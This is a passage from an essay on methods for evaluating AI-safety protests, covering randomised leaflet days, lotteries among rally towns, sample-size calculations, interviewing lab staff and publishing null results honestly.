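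The other option is to add dates. *Short-Run Multi-Outcome Effects of Nightlife Regulation in San Juan* (2025) studies a single city and combines placebo cities with placebo dates. For the labs, using four other labs on the day of the march and 16 earlier dates at the targeted lab would give 20 comparisons and a lowest possible p-value of 1 ÷ 21. But someone must have measured the same thing on all 16 earlier dates, which is realistic for press statements but not for staff surveys.

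### Leaflets on randomly chosen days

Activists can avoid relying on a handful of labs by randomising days at one lab. Volunteers would stand outside the same office on 20 working days and hand everyone a card with a link to the survey. On ten of those days, drawn at random, they would also hand out a leaflet explaining the conditional pause. The ten days could be chosen in 184,756 ways, so the number of possible comparisons would no longer be a constraint. The draw also makes news of an incident equally likely to fall on a leaflet day or on one of the others.

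Comparing days with and without leaflets has a weakness, because someone who reads the leaflet on Monday may still remember it when answering the survey on Tuesday, a day without leaflets. That would make the two kinds of day look more alike. The volunteers could instead shuffle leaflets about the pause together with leaflets about something unrelated, so that chance decides which one each person gets. Each kind would have its own link to the same survey.

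Few people will answer. If 5% do, getting 385 answers for each version of the leaflet would take 15,400 leaflets, nearly three times Anthropic's estimated staff. A more realistic 2,000 leaflets would bring in about 50 answers for each version, enough to detect only differences of 28 points or more. The people who answer after reading about a pause may also be those who liked the idea.

A small team would learn more by testing its wording. It could hand out leaflets, half asking for a "pause" and half for "pacing", and count how many people scan the code on each version to read more. If 3% scan one version and 6% the other, about 750 leaflets of each are enough to detect the difference. Scans measure curiosity rather than agreement, but they would test the belief that "pacing" won over lab employees whom "pause" would have put off.

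### Protests in many cities on one day

The walkout of 20 October 2026 came closest to the mass protests that economists have studied. According to KQED, activists rallied in 50 American cities and college campuses. Comparing those places with others could show whether rallies bring in new members or local news coverage. It couldn't show whether rallies affect the labs, because the labs don't have a separate branch in each place to compare.

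The main obstacle is that local hosts decided where the walkouts took place. On its page *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the organiser, Irreplaceable, invited anyone to host one. Towns with activists keen enough to do so would probably have gained more members that month than other towns, even without a walkout.

News of a protest also reaches other cities. NewsRadio 560 WHYN in Springfield, Massachusetts, posted *Boston-Area College Students To Participate In Nationwide Demonstration On A-I Development* (2026) on its site, and Newsradio 95 WXTK (2026) on Cape Cod ran the same item. Researchers using Springfield as a comparison city for Boston would find coverage of the walkout in both.

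Organisers could solve the first problem by drawing lots. If 50 towns volunteer, a random half could rally on the chosen day and the rest four weeks later. Until then, the late towns would serve as a comparison without a rally. If hosts who are ready object to waiting, every town could rally on the same day, with a random half getting money or a paid organiser. That would measure the effect of a bigger rally, not of having one at all. With 25 towns in each half, the team could detect only a large difference, about 0.8 standard deviations. If most towns gain between 10 and 30 members in a month, the standard deviation is about ten, so the rallies would have to bring in about eight more members per town.

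Rain can't replace the lottery because these protests are too small. The Tea Party study covered hundreds of thousands of protesters, but only about two dozen people came to the rally at OpenAI in October, and News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported dozens of students at a campus north of New York City. If each of the 50 places drew about two dozen people, there were about 1,200 protesters nationwide. Rain that kept a third of them home would remove eight people from each wet place. Even if each missing protester would have added 12.6 votes, as the Tea Party estimate implies, the difference would be about 100 votes per place, or 0.02% of a city of half a million. A march on one lab happens in a single place, so there would be no wet and dry places to compare.

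### Asking the people who decided

If a lab changes its position, interviews are the quickest way to get the dates and documents needed for process tracing. Useful interviewees include executives and the policy and communications staff who draft statements and know which version came first. Former employees can usually speak more freely, although some have a grievance.

Executives have good reasons to play down a protest's influence. OpenAI would not call its new safeguards a direct reaction even to the Hugging Face breach, so it is very unlikely to credit a protest by 200 people. Sympathetic employees may overstate the protest's influence to please an activist interviewer. Interviewees may also misremember, and people who refuse to be interviewed may differ from those who agree.

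The interviewer can reduce these biases:

- Someone outside the movement should conduct the interviews, and promise not to publish names.
- The first question should be how the decision came about. The interviewer should mention the protest only after the interviewee has given a full account, since an unprompted mention is worth much more than a polite yes.
- Each person should be interviewed separately, soon after the decision, and asked for something with a date on it, such as a calendar entry or a draft.
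- The list of possible influences should include a protest that took place after the decision. If several people credit that one too, their answers about the real one are worth little.

One executive's denial that a march influenced a lab's decision is weak evidence. If five people separately described the meeting where the lab made the decision, and dated it to before the organisers announced the march, their accounts would come close to ruling the march out as a cause.

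### Publishing a result that nobody wanted

The groups that organise the protests have the membership records and the motive to study them, but they also need donors to believe that protests work. They may not publish a finding of no effect, and they may have tested many outcomes before finding one that shows an effect. With four independent outcomes, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%.

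Social Change Lab handled this fairly well in 2022. It registered its plan, published the data, and reported that concern about climate change and support for Just Stop Oil's goals had not measurably changed. The one outcome that did change, willingness to take part in activism, had a p-value of 0.02. This rose to 0.09 after a correction for testing five outcomes, which multiplies the smallest p-value by five. Social Change Lab reported both figures and called the evidence weak.

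Social Change Lab had planned two surveys and added a third when the protests kept attracting coverage. This was sensible, and it disclosed the change, but a team that adds surveys whenever it likes can continue until one shows the result it wants. Social Change Lab also attributed the small effect to the war in Ukraine, which had crowded the protests out of the news. That may be right, but an organiser can find such a reason for any disappointing result. The plan should therefore list in advance both the conditions for an extra survey and the events that would make the result unreliable.

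If the organisers run a lab study themselves, they should also set a publication date before the march and give the raw data, without names, to an outsider who will publish the analysis on that date whatever it shows. The outsider could be a university researcher, or a critic of the protests who has agreed to the plan in advance. Funders can help by paying for the evaluation separately and promising that the group won't lose its grant just because of a null result.

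How a null result is worded matters as much as whether it is published. Suppose 100 employees answer a survey before a march and 100 after it, and support for a pause goes from 51% to 53%. The margin of error on that change is about 14 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 16. Neither the organisers nor their critics should report that the march "had no effect", because the survey would show only that the march probably didn't raise support by more than 16 points.
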